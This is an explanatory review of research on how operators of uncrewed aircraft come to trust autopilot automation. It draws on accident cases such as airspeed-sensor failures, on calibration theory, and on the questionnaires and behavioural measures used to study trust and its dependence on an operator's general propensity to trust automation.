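# Operator trust in uncrewed aircraft: prior experience, propensity to trust automation and the design of oversight

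## What operators of uncrewed aircraft do, and what it means to trust automation

An uncrewed air vehicle (UAV) is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Its operator flies or supervises it from a control station, which may be a tablet in a field or a room of screens on another continent. UAVs inspect pipelines, monitor wildfires and fly military reconnaissance. They range from aircraft the size of insects to the Global Hawk, a jet that weighs 6,700 kg. On medium and large UAVs, automation handles most phases of flight, so the operator has to judge when to leave it alone and when to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, explain that judgement partly through trust, which they define more precisely than most people do.

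### The operator's task

A radio data link carries commands from the control station to the aircraft and returns its position, airspeed, engine readings and sometimes camera pictures. According to Hobbs's survey of human-factors problems, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a command takes around 100 milliseconds to reach an aircraft through a nearby ground antenna, with a similar delay on the way back. Through a satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Even delays of less than 100 milliseconds can impair a person's steering, so an aircraft that needed constant corrections from the ground would be hard to control by satellite and could not tolerate a break in the link. Virtually all uncrewed aircraft therefore have some automation on board. They also need a lost-link procedure, a pre-programmed manoeuvre such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position, which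 begins once an outage has lasted a set time.

The amount of flying that operators do by hand varies widely. Someone flying a small rotorcraft within sight may steer it with sticks. The ScanEagle, a survey aircraft with a wingspan of 3.1 m, has no such controls. Its operator sends positions, altitudes and airspeeds, and the autopilot calculates how to move the control surfaces. On a long transit, the operator may do little more than load a route and watch. *The unseen hand*, Marchbank's article on drones and human factors, gives the usual terms for this range. A person "in the loop" makes the decisions at every stage of the flight. A person "on the loop" oversees automation that acts without prior approval, and can take over. With the person "out of the loop", the aircraft flies on its own and reports back afterwards. Trust matters most for a person on the loop, who can step in but does not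 have to.

An operator on the ground also has less information than a pilot on board would have. The operator cannot hear the engine change pitch, feel turbulence or smell smoke. Hobbs quotes one operator who had commanded a climb to a set altitude and did not realise that the throttle had stuck until the aircraft was 300 feet too high.

Operators of uncrewed aircraft often cannot take over and fly better than the automation. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large UAVs. The pilots commonly remarked that they could not fly the aircraft manually when something went wrong, and that the automation was often better at a given task than they would have been. Yet the law in many countries makes a human operator responsible for the aircraft. When the operator cannot fly manually, intervention, meaning overriding the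 automation or taking over a task from it, may amount to giving the autopilot a different instruction.

The automation is also not good enough for the operator to ignore. Hobbs reports that in 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9s, which are large armed UAVs, per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. He attributes the higher accident rate of UAVs partly to components and missing backups, and partly to designers who gave too little thought to the operator.

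### A sensor fails in transit

Suppose a UAV is flying a planned route, an hour from base, when its airspeed reading jumps. The air-data sensor measures airspeed by comparing the pressure of oncoming air in a forward-facing tube, the pitot probe, with the pressure of the surrounding air, sensed through ports on the side. At low speeds the difference is ½ρv², where ρ is air density and v is airspeed, so the computer can solve for v. Ice or dirt in the tube distorts the measured pressure and therefore the calculated speed. This fault is realistic. Four of the nine pilots Grindley and colleagues interviewed chose an air-data failure when asked about an event in which the system had called for intervention.

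Airspeed matters because a wing that meets the air too slowly, or at too steep an angle, stalls, which means it loses lift and the aircraft drops. An autopilot that receives a falsely high speed reading will raise the nose to slow down, and may cause a stall. The operator sees the same false speed because the display and the autopilot share the sensor. To detect the error, the operator has to compare the reading with other evidence, such as ground speed from satellite navigation, the angle of the nose or the engine power.

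Suppose this UAV has a fallback mode that ignores airspeed and holds a safe nose angle and engine power. If the fallback has engaged, the operator should probably wait, but otherwise waiting may lead to the loss of the aircraft.

An accident in Queensland in January 2019 shows how little time a crew can have to respond when an autopilot acts on a false reading. The ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving an Insitu ScanEagle X200 unmanned aircraft system* (2019) traced the loss of a ScanEagle to grease and debris in its pitot system. The airspeed reading rose to 70 knots against a target of 53, so the autopilot pitched the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It recovered by itself after losing 579 feet. At about that time an airspeed warning came up, and the crew started on the checklist, which would have moved the autopilot onto control laws that did not depend on the false reading. They were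 still working through it when the aircraft stalled again, losing 778 feet and recovering with about 150 feet to spare. The next stall began with only 591 feet of height available, and the aircraft hit the ground less than four minutes after launch.

Intervening can itself do harm. An operator who reacts to the false number by commanding more speed or a lower nose may upset an aircraft that was coping and, over a satellite link, will see the result a second late. Even a harmless intervention can end the mission and distract the operator from everything else. Operators can also err by keeping control of an aircraft that would do better alone. Marchbank describes a Global Hawk that crashed in North Dakota in August 2021 after its ground workstation locked up. The aircraft was programmed to return to base after such a failure, but the pilot, whether from distrust or confusion, did not cut the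 link, so the automation did not fly the return as programmed. The aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. The Air Force's investigators found that it would have descended normally and been on a normal approach to landing if the pilot had cut the link.

### Trust as an attitude

Most of this research starts from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation. Both conditions matter, because an operator would not need to trust the fallback mode if they knew it would work, or if nobody minded losing the aircraft.

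Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that writers on trust between people usually call it a willingness, while automation researchers call it an attitude. Others have defined trust as the act of relying itself. Lee and See argue against this using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Behaviour depends on many other things too, such as workload, self-confidence and how well the person grasps the situation, so a researcher who defined trust as behaviour would be counting the effects of all of these as trust.

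Scholz, Kraus and Miller, in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024), similarly distinguish three trust variables that lead to behaviour. The table applies these four terms, the three variables and behaviour, to the failed sensor.

| Term | What it is | In the sensor failure |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | A fairly stable tendency to trust automation in general | The operator usually gives machines the benefit of the doubt |
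| Perceived trustworthiness | A judgement of how far one particular system deserves trust | The operator thinks this autopilot handles sensor faults well |
| Intention to rely | Willingness to depend on it in this situation | The operator means to leave the fallback mode flying |
| Reliance | Leaving the task to the automation | The operator sends no command |

Each step influences the next, and the outcome affects the operator's later trust. If the aircraft settles down, the operator's opinion of the autopilot improves before the next fault. Over years, many such episodes may also shift the operator's general propensity to trust automation. But an operator who always takes over at once never finds out what the automation would have done, so a low opinion of it can persist for lack of evidence against it.

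Scholz, Kraus and Miller describe perceived trustworthiness as an attitude, which is roughly how Lee and See describe trust. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, warns that people often confuse the trustworthiness of the automation, which engineers can measure, with the user's trust in it, so the word "perceived" should be kept. An autopilot's record with failed sensors, for example, is evidence of its trustworthiness, but the operator may never have seen that record.

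Operators also can't always act on their intentions. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. Conversely, a UAV operator with no manual controls, or no link to the aircraft, has to rely on the automation whether or not they trust it. Behavior is therefore a poor measure of trust, so researchers also use questionnaires.

In studies of alerts, "reliance" has the narrower meaning of carrying on without checking while no alert sounds, and "compliance" means acting on an alert. An operator who doesn't check the airspeed because no warning has sounded is relying on the warning system, and complies with it by running the checklist when the warning sounds.

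### What trust draws on

A 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, which covered 101 papers and 127 studies by Sheridan's count, sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust, or propensity, is a person's general tendency to trust automation, shaped by factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as the task, the type of system and the risk, and on internal ones, such as mood or confidence in one's own skill. Learned trust comes from experience. Part of it forms before the operator uses the system, based on earlier systems and reputation, and part of it changes during use.

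All three layers affect trust in the sensor failure. A generally trusting operator might still want to take over because the UAV is above a town, or because a similar aircraft once performed badly. Hours flown as a pilot on board an aircraft affect learned trust by giving the operator earlier systems to compare with this one, and may affect situational trust by raising the operator's confidence in taking over. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak et al. (2017) drew on the framework's situational layer to argue that trust might differ between domains of technology. If so, results from cars or factories need checking before anyone applies them to UAVs.

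The layers describe where trust comes from. Lee and See also identify three kinds of knowledge about the automation that could justify an operator's trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

Judging automation by its performance can lead to a different conclusion from judging it by its process, as in the ScanEagle case. An observer going by performance might have felt reassured, because the aircraft had stalled twice and recovered both times. Someone who understood the process would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because the autopilot was causing the stalls and would keep causing them as long as it acted on the false airspeed. Before launch, one pilot had remarked that the airspeed reading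 was slow to fall after a pressure test, but the crew did not recognise this as a sign of a blockage. The operator's refresher training afterwards covered how the system works and what a blocked tube looks like on the display, and included several hours of simulated failures.

People well above the level of the crew can also lack process knowledge. Ice in the pitot head led to the stall and crash of a Watchkeeper, a British military UAV, in February 2017. Janes reported that a former head of the UK's Defence Safety Authority later criticised the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". Knowing the automation's purpose would matter too. A return-to-base routine designed for a lost link may depend on good airspeed data, and an operator who knows that will not count on it to rescue an aircraft without such data.

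Lee and See add that trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds but can collapse when it has only one. For example, an operator who knows only that the autopilot has never failed has no way to interpret its first failure.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Misuse means relying on automation for a job it can't do well, while disuse means rejecting automation that could have done the job. One of Lee and See's examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene as a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers, and so lost much of their benefit, as an example of disuse.

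Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do in a given situation. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little can lead to disuse. Trust can match capability on average and still lack two other qualities that Lee and See want. Resolution means that a large change in capability produces a similarly large change in trust, and specificity means that the operator trusts the right function at the right moment. An operator with specific trust could still trust the UAV's navigation after the air-data failure but no longer trust its speed control.

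The aim is for operators' trust to match how well the automation performs in each situation, not simply for them to trust it more. In an example with invented numbers, the automation recovers 95 aircraft in 100 when the fallback mode has engaged, and an intervening operator recovers 85. When the fallback has not engaged, the automation recovers 20 in 100 and the operator 70. If there are 200 sensor failures and the fallback engages in half of them, operators who always wait recover 115 aircraft, and those who always step in recover 155. Operators who can tell whether the fallback has engaged, and step in only when it has not, recover 165. In a second case, the fallback engages nine times in ten. Always waiting then recovers more aircraft than always stepping in, 175 against 167, but telling the conditions apart still does best, at 185. Raising operators' trust across the board would lose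 aircraft in the first case and help in the second. A display that showed whether the fallback had engaged could help in both.

In each case, the comparison is between the automation and this operator, with this link and this display, rather than between the automation and perfection. Grindley and colleagues note that an operator may sensibly leave a task to automation that does it somewhat worse than they would, if that frees their attention for something more important. They also note that the calibration of trust stops mattering when the operator and the automation succeed and fail in the same cases. An operator who has only the false airspeed to go on is close to that position, because taking over would mean flying on the same bad number.

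## How trust is measured: questionnaires and behaviour

To find out whether an operator's trust is well calibrated, researchers must compare a measure of that trust with the automation's record. Some use questionnaires to measure what people think of the automation, and others observe what people do with it. The field has no standard questionnaire. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) identified 30 in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, besides many single questions that researchers had written for their own studies. Some questionnaires cover machines in general and measure propensity to trust automation, while others cover a particular system, such as an autopilot, and measure the operator's view of it.

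### Questions about automation in general

People completing the PTT-A scale, which Scholz, Kraus and Miller introduced in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, rate their agreement with statements about "automated technological systems" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover four facets. Three are beliefs about such systems: competence (they can do their job), benevolence (they serve the user's interests) and integrity (they hold to sound principles). The fourth, trusting stance, is a readiness to accept risk in an unclear situation and to feel comfortable about it.

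Scholz, Kraus and Miller started from 609 statements in 52 existing questionnaires. Only 315 of these fit their scheme, partly because some of the others measured different things, such as how much a person enjoys using a machine. They tested a pool of 47 statements on a British online panel, kept the data from 669 people who answered carefully, and cut the pool to a 14-item scale and a six-item short form.

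Scholz, Kraus and Miller then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. The four facets were hard to separate. The typical correlation between two of them was 0.78, so people who thought machines competent mostly credited them with goodwill too. The researchers therefore recommend a single overall score. The six-item form measures trust nearly as well as the 14-item form. Their correlations with the general factor behind all 47 statements are 0.92 and 0.96. Participants considered about 35% of the benevolence and integrity statements unanswerable for a machine, but their answers to these followed the same pattern as the rest, and some of these statements stayed in the scale.

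A measure of a stable tendency should give similar results when repeated. Some participants completed the PTT-A questionnaire again about a year later, and the agreement between their scores was acceptable, comparable to that for agreeableness, a standard personality trait. The scale also predicted how people judged two robots in videos of less than a minute better than their propensity to trust other people did. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Participants imagined sending part of £10 to an unfamiliar robot, which might send some of it back, but they did not supervise any automation. Those with higher PTT-A scores sent more, but propensity to trust people predicted the sums about equally well.

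Questionnaires with narrower wording may predict behaviour better. Jessup and colleagues (2019) adapted a six-item questionnaire by replacing the word "technology" with "automated agent". Fifty-five people filled in this version and two others, then placed bets in a game with a small humanoid robot as partner. Only the adapted version predicted both how trustworthy they found the robot and how they bet. Scholz, Kraus and Miller accept that a narrower questionnaire may predict better, but warn that one written for a single application becomes hard to interpret. For instance, a version about autopilots would probably predict UAV operators' behaviour better than one about technology, but the answers would also reflect trust learned from using past autopilots, which is distinct from propensity.

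### The twelve-item checklist

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in a particular system is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of its statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". People rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single trust score, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, then average all twelve ratings.

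Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the checklist from a study of words, which they describe in an earlier report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). They asked seven graduate students of English or linguistics which words had to do with trust. Another 120 people rated 96 words for how closely they related to trust or to distrust. A further 30 people compared pairs of the 30 most relevant words, and the researchers based the twelve statements on the resulting clusters of similar words.

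Ratings of the 96 words for trust and for distrust had a correlation of about −0.95, and Jian and colleagues concluded that the two are opposites. But different people rated the words for trust and for distrust, and none of them were judging a machine they had used. The result shows that the more strongly an English word is associated with trust, the less strongly it is associated with distrust. A person could still both trust and distrust the same autopilot, for example by trusting its navigation and distrusting its speed control.

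Validation with people judging actual or described systems came later. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two studies of the full checklist, each with 270 people who read a short story about a system such as a self-driving car or a medical app. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the story described good performance rather than bad, a very large difference. The twelve answers were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1). With trust scores included, the statistical model explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intention to use the system. That figure may be partly due to the similarity of the questions, since people rated "I can trust" the system and "I would follow" its recommendation minutes apart, about the same story. The researchers did not test whether people would actually follow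 the recommendation.

Twelve questions are too many to ask during a task, so the same team extracted a short form with three statements: that the person is confident in the system, that it is reliable, and that they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short form also distinguished good systems from bad and predicted intentions about as well as the full checklist. All three statements are positive, so the short form does not measure distrust separately.

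Researchers dispute whether distrust needs its own score. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot, one behaving well and the other badly. A model with a single trust factor fitted the answers poorly, scoring 0.157 on a standard index of misfit for which they wanted a value below 0.06. Separating trust from distrust and dropping two statements lowered the index to 0.110, which was still too high. Scharowski and colleagues recommend two separate scores, and see trust and distrust as distinct attitudes that can coexist.

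*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors, but suggests another possible explanation. All the distrust statements in the checklist are worded negatively and all the trust statements positively, so people who respond differently to negative wording would produce the same pattern. The checklist can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it has no positively worded statements about distrust. When measuring a UAV operator's trust, it is safer to report both scores, since an average near the middle of the scale could come from indifference or from strong trust mixed with strong suspicion.

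One of the two statements that Scharowski and colleagues would drop is "I am familiar with the system". The statement is a serious problem for research on experience. If a veteran operator rates it 7 and a newcomer rates it 1, and they rate every other statement the same, the veteran's average is still half a point higher, which a researcher could easily mistake for greater trust.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original checklist skews answers towards the positive. A mean of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that operators trust a system, although a difference between two displays may still be informative if both groups answered the same form. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) reanalysed earlier experiments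 that used both the checklist and a questionnaire by Chancey and colleagues about a system's performance, process and purpose. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, so a finding about "trust" from one questionnaire may not appear with the other, even if both studies were sound.

### Comparing one group with another

Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2024) introduced the System Trustworthiness Scale, which measures perceived trustworthiness under Lee and See's three headings of performance, process and purpose. In the failed airspeed sensor case, an operator could rate the autopilot high for purpose and low for process, a difference that a single score would not show.

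Researchers often want to compare average scores, for example between operators with and without crewed experience. The comparison is sound only if the questionnaire has measurement equivalence, meaning that people in both groups interpret and answer it in the same way. A simple model of one answer shows why:

x = τ + λη + e

Here x is the answer, η is the person's underlying judgement of the system, λ is how strongly the answer rises with that judgement, τ is the group's starting point on the answer scale, and e is random error. If λ is the same in both groups, the difference between their average answers is

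(τ₁ − τ₂) + λ(η₁ − η₂)

where η₁ and η₂ are now the group averages. Only the second part concerns the system. Suppose that former airline pilots and people who have never flown hold exactly the same opinion of a UAV's autopilot, but the pilots keep the top marks for equipment that meets airline standards. Their τ might be half a point lower. The averages would then differ by half a point, and a researcher might report that flying experience reduces trust when it had only changed how people use the scale.

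In *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks*, Harris, Alarcon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scale measures the same thing in different tasks. They fitted the same model to answers from two tasks and found that it held in both, which gives researchers some grounds for comparing scores between those tasks. The result does not justify comparing scores between kinds of operator, because pilots and non-pilots could still interpret the scale's statements differently while doing the same task.

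Testing that would take more people than most UAV studies can recruit. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least ten people, and ideally twenty, for each number the model estimates. Even a three-item questionnaire involves nine such numbers per group (a τ, a λ and an error variance for each item), so each group needs at least 90 people. A survey of 38 UAV operators is far too small.

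### What operators do

Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting the operator. The table lists the usual behavioural measures, using the airspeed failure as the example. The last column gives one reason other than trust why an operator might behave that way.

| Measure | What researchers record | In the airspeed failure | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | How often the operator hands a task to the automation | The operator switches on the fallback mode | Too much other work |
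| Compliance | How often the operator acts on an alert or prompt | The operator runs the checklist when the warning appears | A rule that requires it |
| Reliance | How often the operator carries on without checking while no alert sounds | The operator does not compare airspeed with ground speed | Inattention |
| Intervention | How often, and when, the operator overrides the automation | The operator commands a different nose angle | Confidence in their own skill |
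| Response time | Seconds from an event to the operator's action | The time from the warning to the first command | A delay in the satellite link |

Many aviation experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), in which a participant does several flight-like tasks at once on a computer. They watch gauges for abnormal readings, hold a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, retune radios when a message carries the right call sign, and switch pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level. An experimenter can automate one of these tasks, make the automation fail at a chosen moment, and time how long the participant takes to notice. Checking the automation takes attention away from the other tasks, much as it would for an operator who also has to watch a camera feed and answer a radio.

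However, the MATB does not put an aircraft at risk, and trust as Lee and See define it requires the person to have something to lose. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that studies often do not build this vulnerability fully into their designs. When nothing is at stake, a participant may leave the automation alone because they don't care what happens rather than because they trust it.

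An operator who accepts a proposed route may be relying on the automation, or may have been about to choose the same route anyway. To separate agreement from reliance, some experimenters ask for an answer before and after the automation gives its advice, and count how often people switch. The 75 participants in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tried to recognise an image, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. This method suits a memory test better than an aircraft stall, where the operator may have no time to answer twice.

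### When acceptance matches reliability

Comparing how often an operator accepts the automation's decisions with how often those decisions are right can be a badly misleading check of calibration. Suppose the automation makes 100 decisions and gets 90 right. If the operator accepts 85 of the right decisions and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 91%, close to the automation's 90% reliability, even though the operator has accepted 60% of its errors.

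The table compares this operator, A, with two others. It assumes that each decision has only two options, so rejecting a right decision produces a mistake and rejecting a wrong one corrects it.

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Acceptance | Errors that get through | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 85 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 91% | 60% | 89 |
| Operator B | 89 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 91% | 20% | 97 |
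| Operator who accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 90 |

Operators A and B have the same acceptance rate, but A caught four of the automation's errors and introduced five, while B caught eight and introduced one. A's oversight therefore left the results slightly worse than no oversight. A researcher can see this difference only by counting acceptances separately for the automation's right and wrong decisions.

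Estimating how often an operator accepts the automation's errors requires a large enough sample of errors. If an operator accepts 6 errors out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so the operator might be quite vigilant or hardly vigilant at all. With automation that was right 99% of the time, an experimenter would need about 1,000 decisions to see ten errors. Experiments are more practical when the automation fails often, but participants who meet frequent failures may check more carefully than an operator whose autopilot almost never fails.

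### Ratings during a mission

Researchers usually give questionnaires after a task, but they can observe behaviour during it. An operator may lose trust in the automation after a bad recommendation and regain it before the task ends, and a single rating afterwards would miss both changes. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, expect questionnaires and behaviour to disagree partly because of this difference in timing. Another reason they give is that most questionnaires ask what a person believes about the system, whereas behaviour also depends on how risky the situation seems.

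Participants in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* rated their trust after each of 40 trials by marking a point on a line. A UAV mission doesn't divide neatly into trials, so Hartzler and colleagues devised the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), a rating from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust) that stays on the screen throughout the mission. The operator presses one key to raise the rating, another to lower it and a third to confirm it. A prompt flashes 30 seconds after each report, but operators can change the rating at any time.

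Hartzler and colleagues measured trust through behaviour in a study of 28 people, five of whom had worked as UAV pilots or sensor operators. In four simulated 12-minute missions, participants sent UAVs to find tornado survivors and deliver supplies. The system suggested routes, and the quality of the suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could read a set of suggestions before deciding, or accept or reject it unread. The researchers treated accepting suggestions unread as a sign of high trust, reading them first as moderately low trust, and rejecting them unread as very low trust.

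The ratings were slightly higher when the suggestions were better, averaging 2.98 with good suggestions and 2.66 with poor ones in the first three minutes of a mission. Participants also accepted more suggestions unread when their latest rating was high. This association was modest, with an effect size of 0.26, where 0.3 conventionally counts as medium. The test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

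Participants read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, and accepted only 23 unread. Hartzler and colleagues attribute this mainly to a light workload, since people with time to check will check even an aid they trust. A flaw in the simulation may also have affected participants' choices. Each suggested route started from the UAV's position when the suggestion was made and was not updated, so a participant who accepted late sent the aircraft back to where it had been. Someone could reject such a route for good reasons unrelated to trust.

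Participants often ignored the flashing prompt to rate their trust, and a researcher had to remind them aloud if they had not responded within a minute. Hartzler and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders may have added to the workload, and suggest a simpler choice between trust and no trust for use in the field. That would be quicker for a busy operator, but it could not register a small loss of trust like the one that poor suggestions produced in this study.

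## Propensity to trust automation and the first judgement of an aircraft

An operator about to supervise an unfamiliar UAV has to form some opinion of its automation before seeing it work. They may have read the manual, listened to colleagues or flown a similar aircraft. Where that information is incomplete, they rely on their general view of machines, which propensity questionnaires such as the PTT-A measure. Theorists therefore expect propensity to matter most at the start, and less as the operator sees what the aircraft does. Most of the evidence comes from outside aviation, including baggage screening, office software, household robots and chatbots. The UAV studies asked people who had never flown a UAV to imagine operating one.

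### How a general tendency fills the gap

In *More Than a Feeling*, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) tested a model in which a person's propensity to trust automation affects their trust during use mainly by shaping the trust they form before using the system.

Suppose two operators are told in the same briefing that a new UAV's autopilot can cope with an air-data failure, but are given no record of how it has performed. One believes the claim, and the other suspects that the manufacturer tested the autopilot only in good weather. Without evidence to settle the question, they rely on their general attitudes to automation. If both then watch the autopilot cope with 48 of 50 simulated failures, they have much less reason to disagree.

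Plentiful evidence reduces the influence of propensity only if it is also clear. In research on trust between people, propensity correlated with the intention to trust when information about the other person was ambiguous, but not when it was clear. An operator learns a lot from five hundred uneventful hours about how the autopilot holds altitude, but almost nothing about how it would respond to a blocked pitot tube. After those hours, a trusting operator and a sceptical one might agree about cruising flight but still disagree about the sensor failure. If the theory carries over to UAVs, propensity could still affect trust after long experience in the rare events where the operator may have to intervene.

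Early trust is also easier to change. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) describes trust in automated driving as vague and unstable at first, quick to change with new information, and steadier later. A few informative early flights might therefore remove much of the difference between a trusting operator and a sceptical one.

### Where the tendency comes from

Miller and colleagues trace the propensity to trust automation to a person's general dispositions, including personality, and their history with technology. On this account, someone who has spent years with unreliable software may be wary of a UAV even if they are easygoing about most things.

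Personality seems to explain only a small part of a person's propensity to trust automation. Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2025), in *Trusting the Machine*, gave 114 Swiss students questionnaires on their propensity to trust AI and on the "Big Five" personality traits. In the personality analysis, which included 97 of the students, the five traits together explained 15% of the variation in propensity. Students who were more conscientious or higher in neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, had a lower propensity. Openness, extraversion and agreeableness had no significant effect. Earlier studies differ on which traits matter, and this one used a shortened personality questionnaire and left out eight outlying students. Asking operators about automation directly would be much better than giving them a personality test.

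A higher propensity to trust automation may increase initial trust partly by reducing anxiety. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, a humanoid household robot approached each participant twice, and participants indicated how close they were comfortable letting it come. People with a higher propensity felt less anxious about the robot, which helped to explain why they trusted it more at first. A UAV doesn't approach its operator in this way, so any anxiety would have to come from something else, such as responsibility for a crash.

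### First impressions of a described UAV

*Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019) includes a study by Jensen and colleagues of how people judge a UAV system they have only heard about. The researchers recruited 163 people online who had never operated a UAV. Each watched one of four short videos about a hypothetical system for helping police find human traffickers. All four videos explained the system's purpose. One also covered performance, explaining that the system usually works but that network or software faults can black out the screen or cut the connection for a few seconds. Another also covered process, explaining that onboard algorithms use sensors to steady the flight and that the operator can monitor the system's health and override it. The fourth included both. Participants then imagined operating the system and rated its ability, integrity and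 benevolence from 1 to 7.

Telling participants about the faults raised ability ratings by 0.34 points. The process information raised ability ratings by 0.37 points and integrity ratings by 0.55. Giving participants both raised ability ratings by about 0.35, about as much as either did alone, although the statistical test for this overlap was not significant. Jensen and colleagues call the effect of the fault information a poor sign for calibration. Participants had no failure rate, so they may have taken the admission of "occasional errors" as reassurance that the errors were minor.

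The study measured participants' propensity to trust other people, which *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness in human-agent teamwork* distinguishes from propensity to trust automation. For each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in people, participants rated the UAV's ability 0.16 points lower, but their faith that safeguards would protect the operator if something went wrong was 0.49 points higher. Each point of that faith went with an ability rating 0.38 points higher. Multiplying the last two figures gives a gain of 0.19, which roughly cancels the loss. The study is therefore weak evidence that people who trust others distrust UAVs, and it provides no evidence about propensity to trust automation.

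People who were readier to take financial risks rated the system higher on all three qualities. Those with more faith in the safeguards also rated it higher on all three, so an operator's first opinion of an aircraft may partly be an opinion of the organisation behind it. Among the same 163 people, those who rated the system's ability higher expected to feel less anxious as operators, with a correlation of −0.30. That fits the robot experiment, but it doesn't establish whether being calm makes people think better of a UAV or thinking well of it keeps them calm. Participants didn't supervise anything, so the study also leaves open whether these first impressions would have affected reliance or intervention.

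### What happens once people use the system

In an experiment by Merritt and Ilgen (2008), 255 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid, and answered the same six questions about trust before and after using it. The answers before use reflected the students' dispositions, while those afterwards reflected their history with the aid, and the two sets related differently to other variables. *Trusting Robocop*, a later paper on trust in an autonomous robot, summarises the finding that dispositional trust and extraversion were related to trust in the automation particularly early on, before people had much basis for judging it.

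Merritt and Ilgen also found that students perceived the same aid differently. Those perceptions explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond the effect of the aid's actual characteristics. Two operators could therefore see the same autopilot recover from the same fault and form different opinions of it.

A longer field study followed staff at a German university that replaced paper invoices with an electronic system in August 2020. Researchers surveyed them about a month before launch, shortly after first use, and five and ten months after launch. In all, 313 people answered at least one survey. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how strongly each factor predicted trust in the system with the other measured factors held constant. A dash means the researchers did not measure the factor at that point, and "n.s." means the link was not statistically significant.

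| Factor | Before launch | After first use | Five months | Ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.22 | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| Usability | – | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Reliability | – | 0.22 | 0.30 | n.s. |
| Credibility of its information | – | n.s. | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Propensity to trust automation modestly predicted trust before anyone had used the system, but barely predicted it in the survey after first use. Staff then seem to have judged the system by qualities they could see quickly, such as ease of use, and only later by whether its information was believable. Average trust rose over the ten months, and people who started with more trust did not gain it noticeably faster or slower than the rest.

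This is good evidence for the theory, but an invoice system is unusually easy to learn about. Staff handled invoices as part of their daily work, and a mistake would rarely have been disastrous. A UAV operator may wait years to see how the autopilot handles a particular emergency. Also, only 27% of eligible staff took part, and many of them skipped some of the surveys.

### Does propensity really fade?

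A recent survey seems to point the other way. In *Trust in AI Revisited*, Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026) asked 97 employees of a Swiss bank about ChatGPT. Propensity to trust predicted their trust in it (coefficient 0.34), but their opinion of its performance did not predict trust significantly. The survey repeated one of 105 students in *Propensity Matters* (Karg, Ritz and Asprion, 2025), where performance was the strongest predictor (0.38) and propensity came second (0.26).

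The difference between the two groups in the coefficient for performance may be due to chance. The coefficient was 0.22 among the bank employees, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.48, which includes the students' 0.38. The statistical model also fitted the bank data poorly. Karg and colleagues suggest that the employees may still have been at an early stage of forming trust, because they did not use ChatGPT for their work. If so, the result is what the theory predicts. A single survey can't show whether propensity would have mattered less for the same people a year later.

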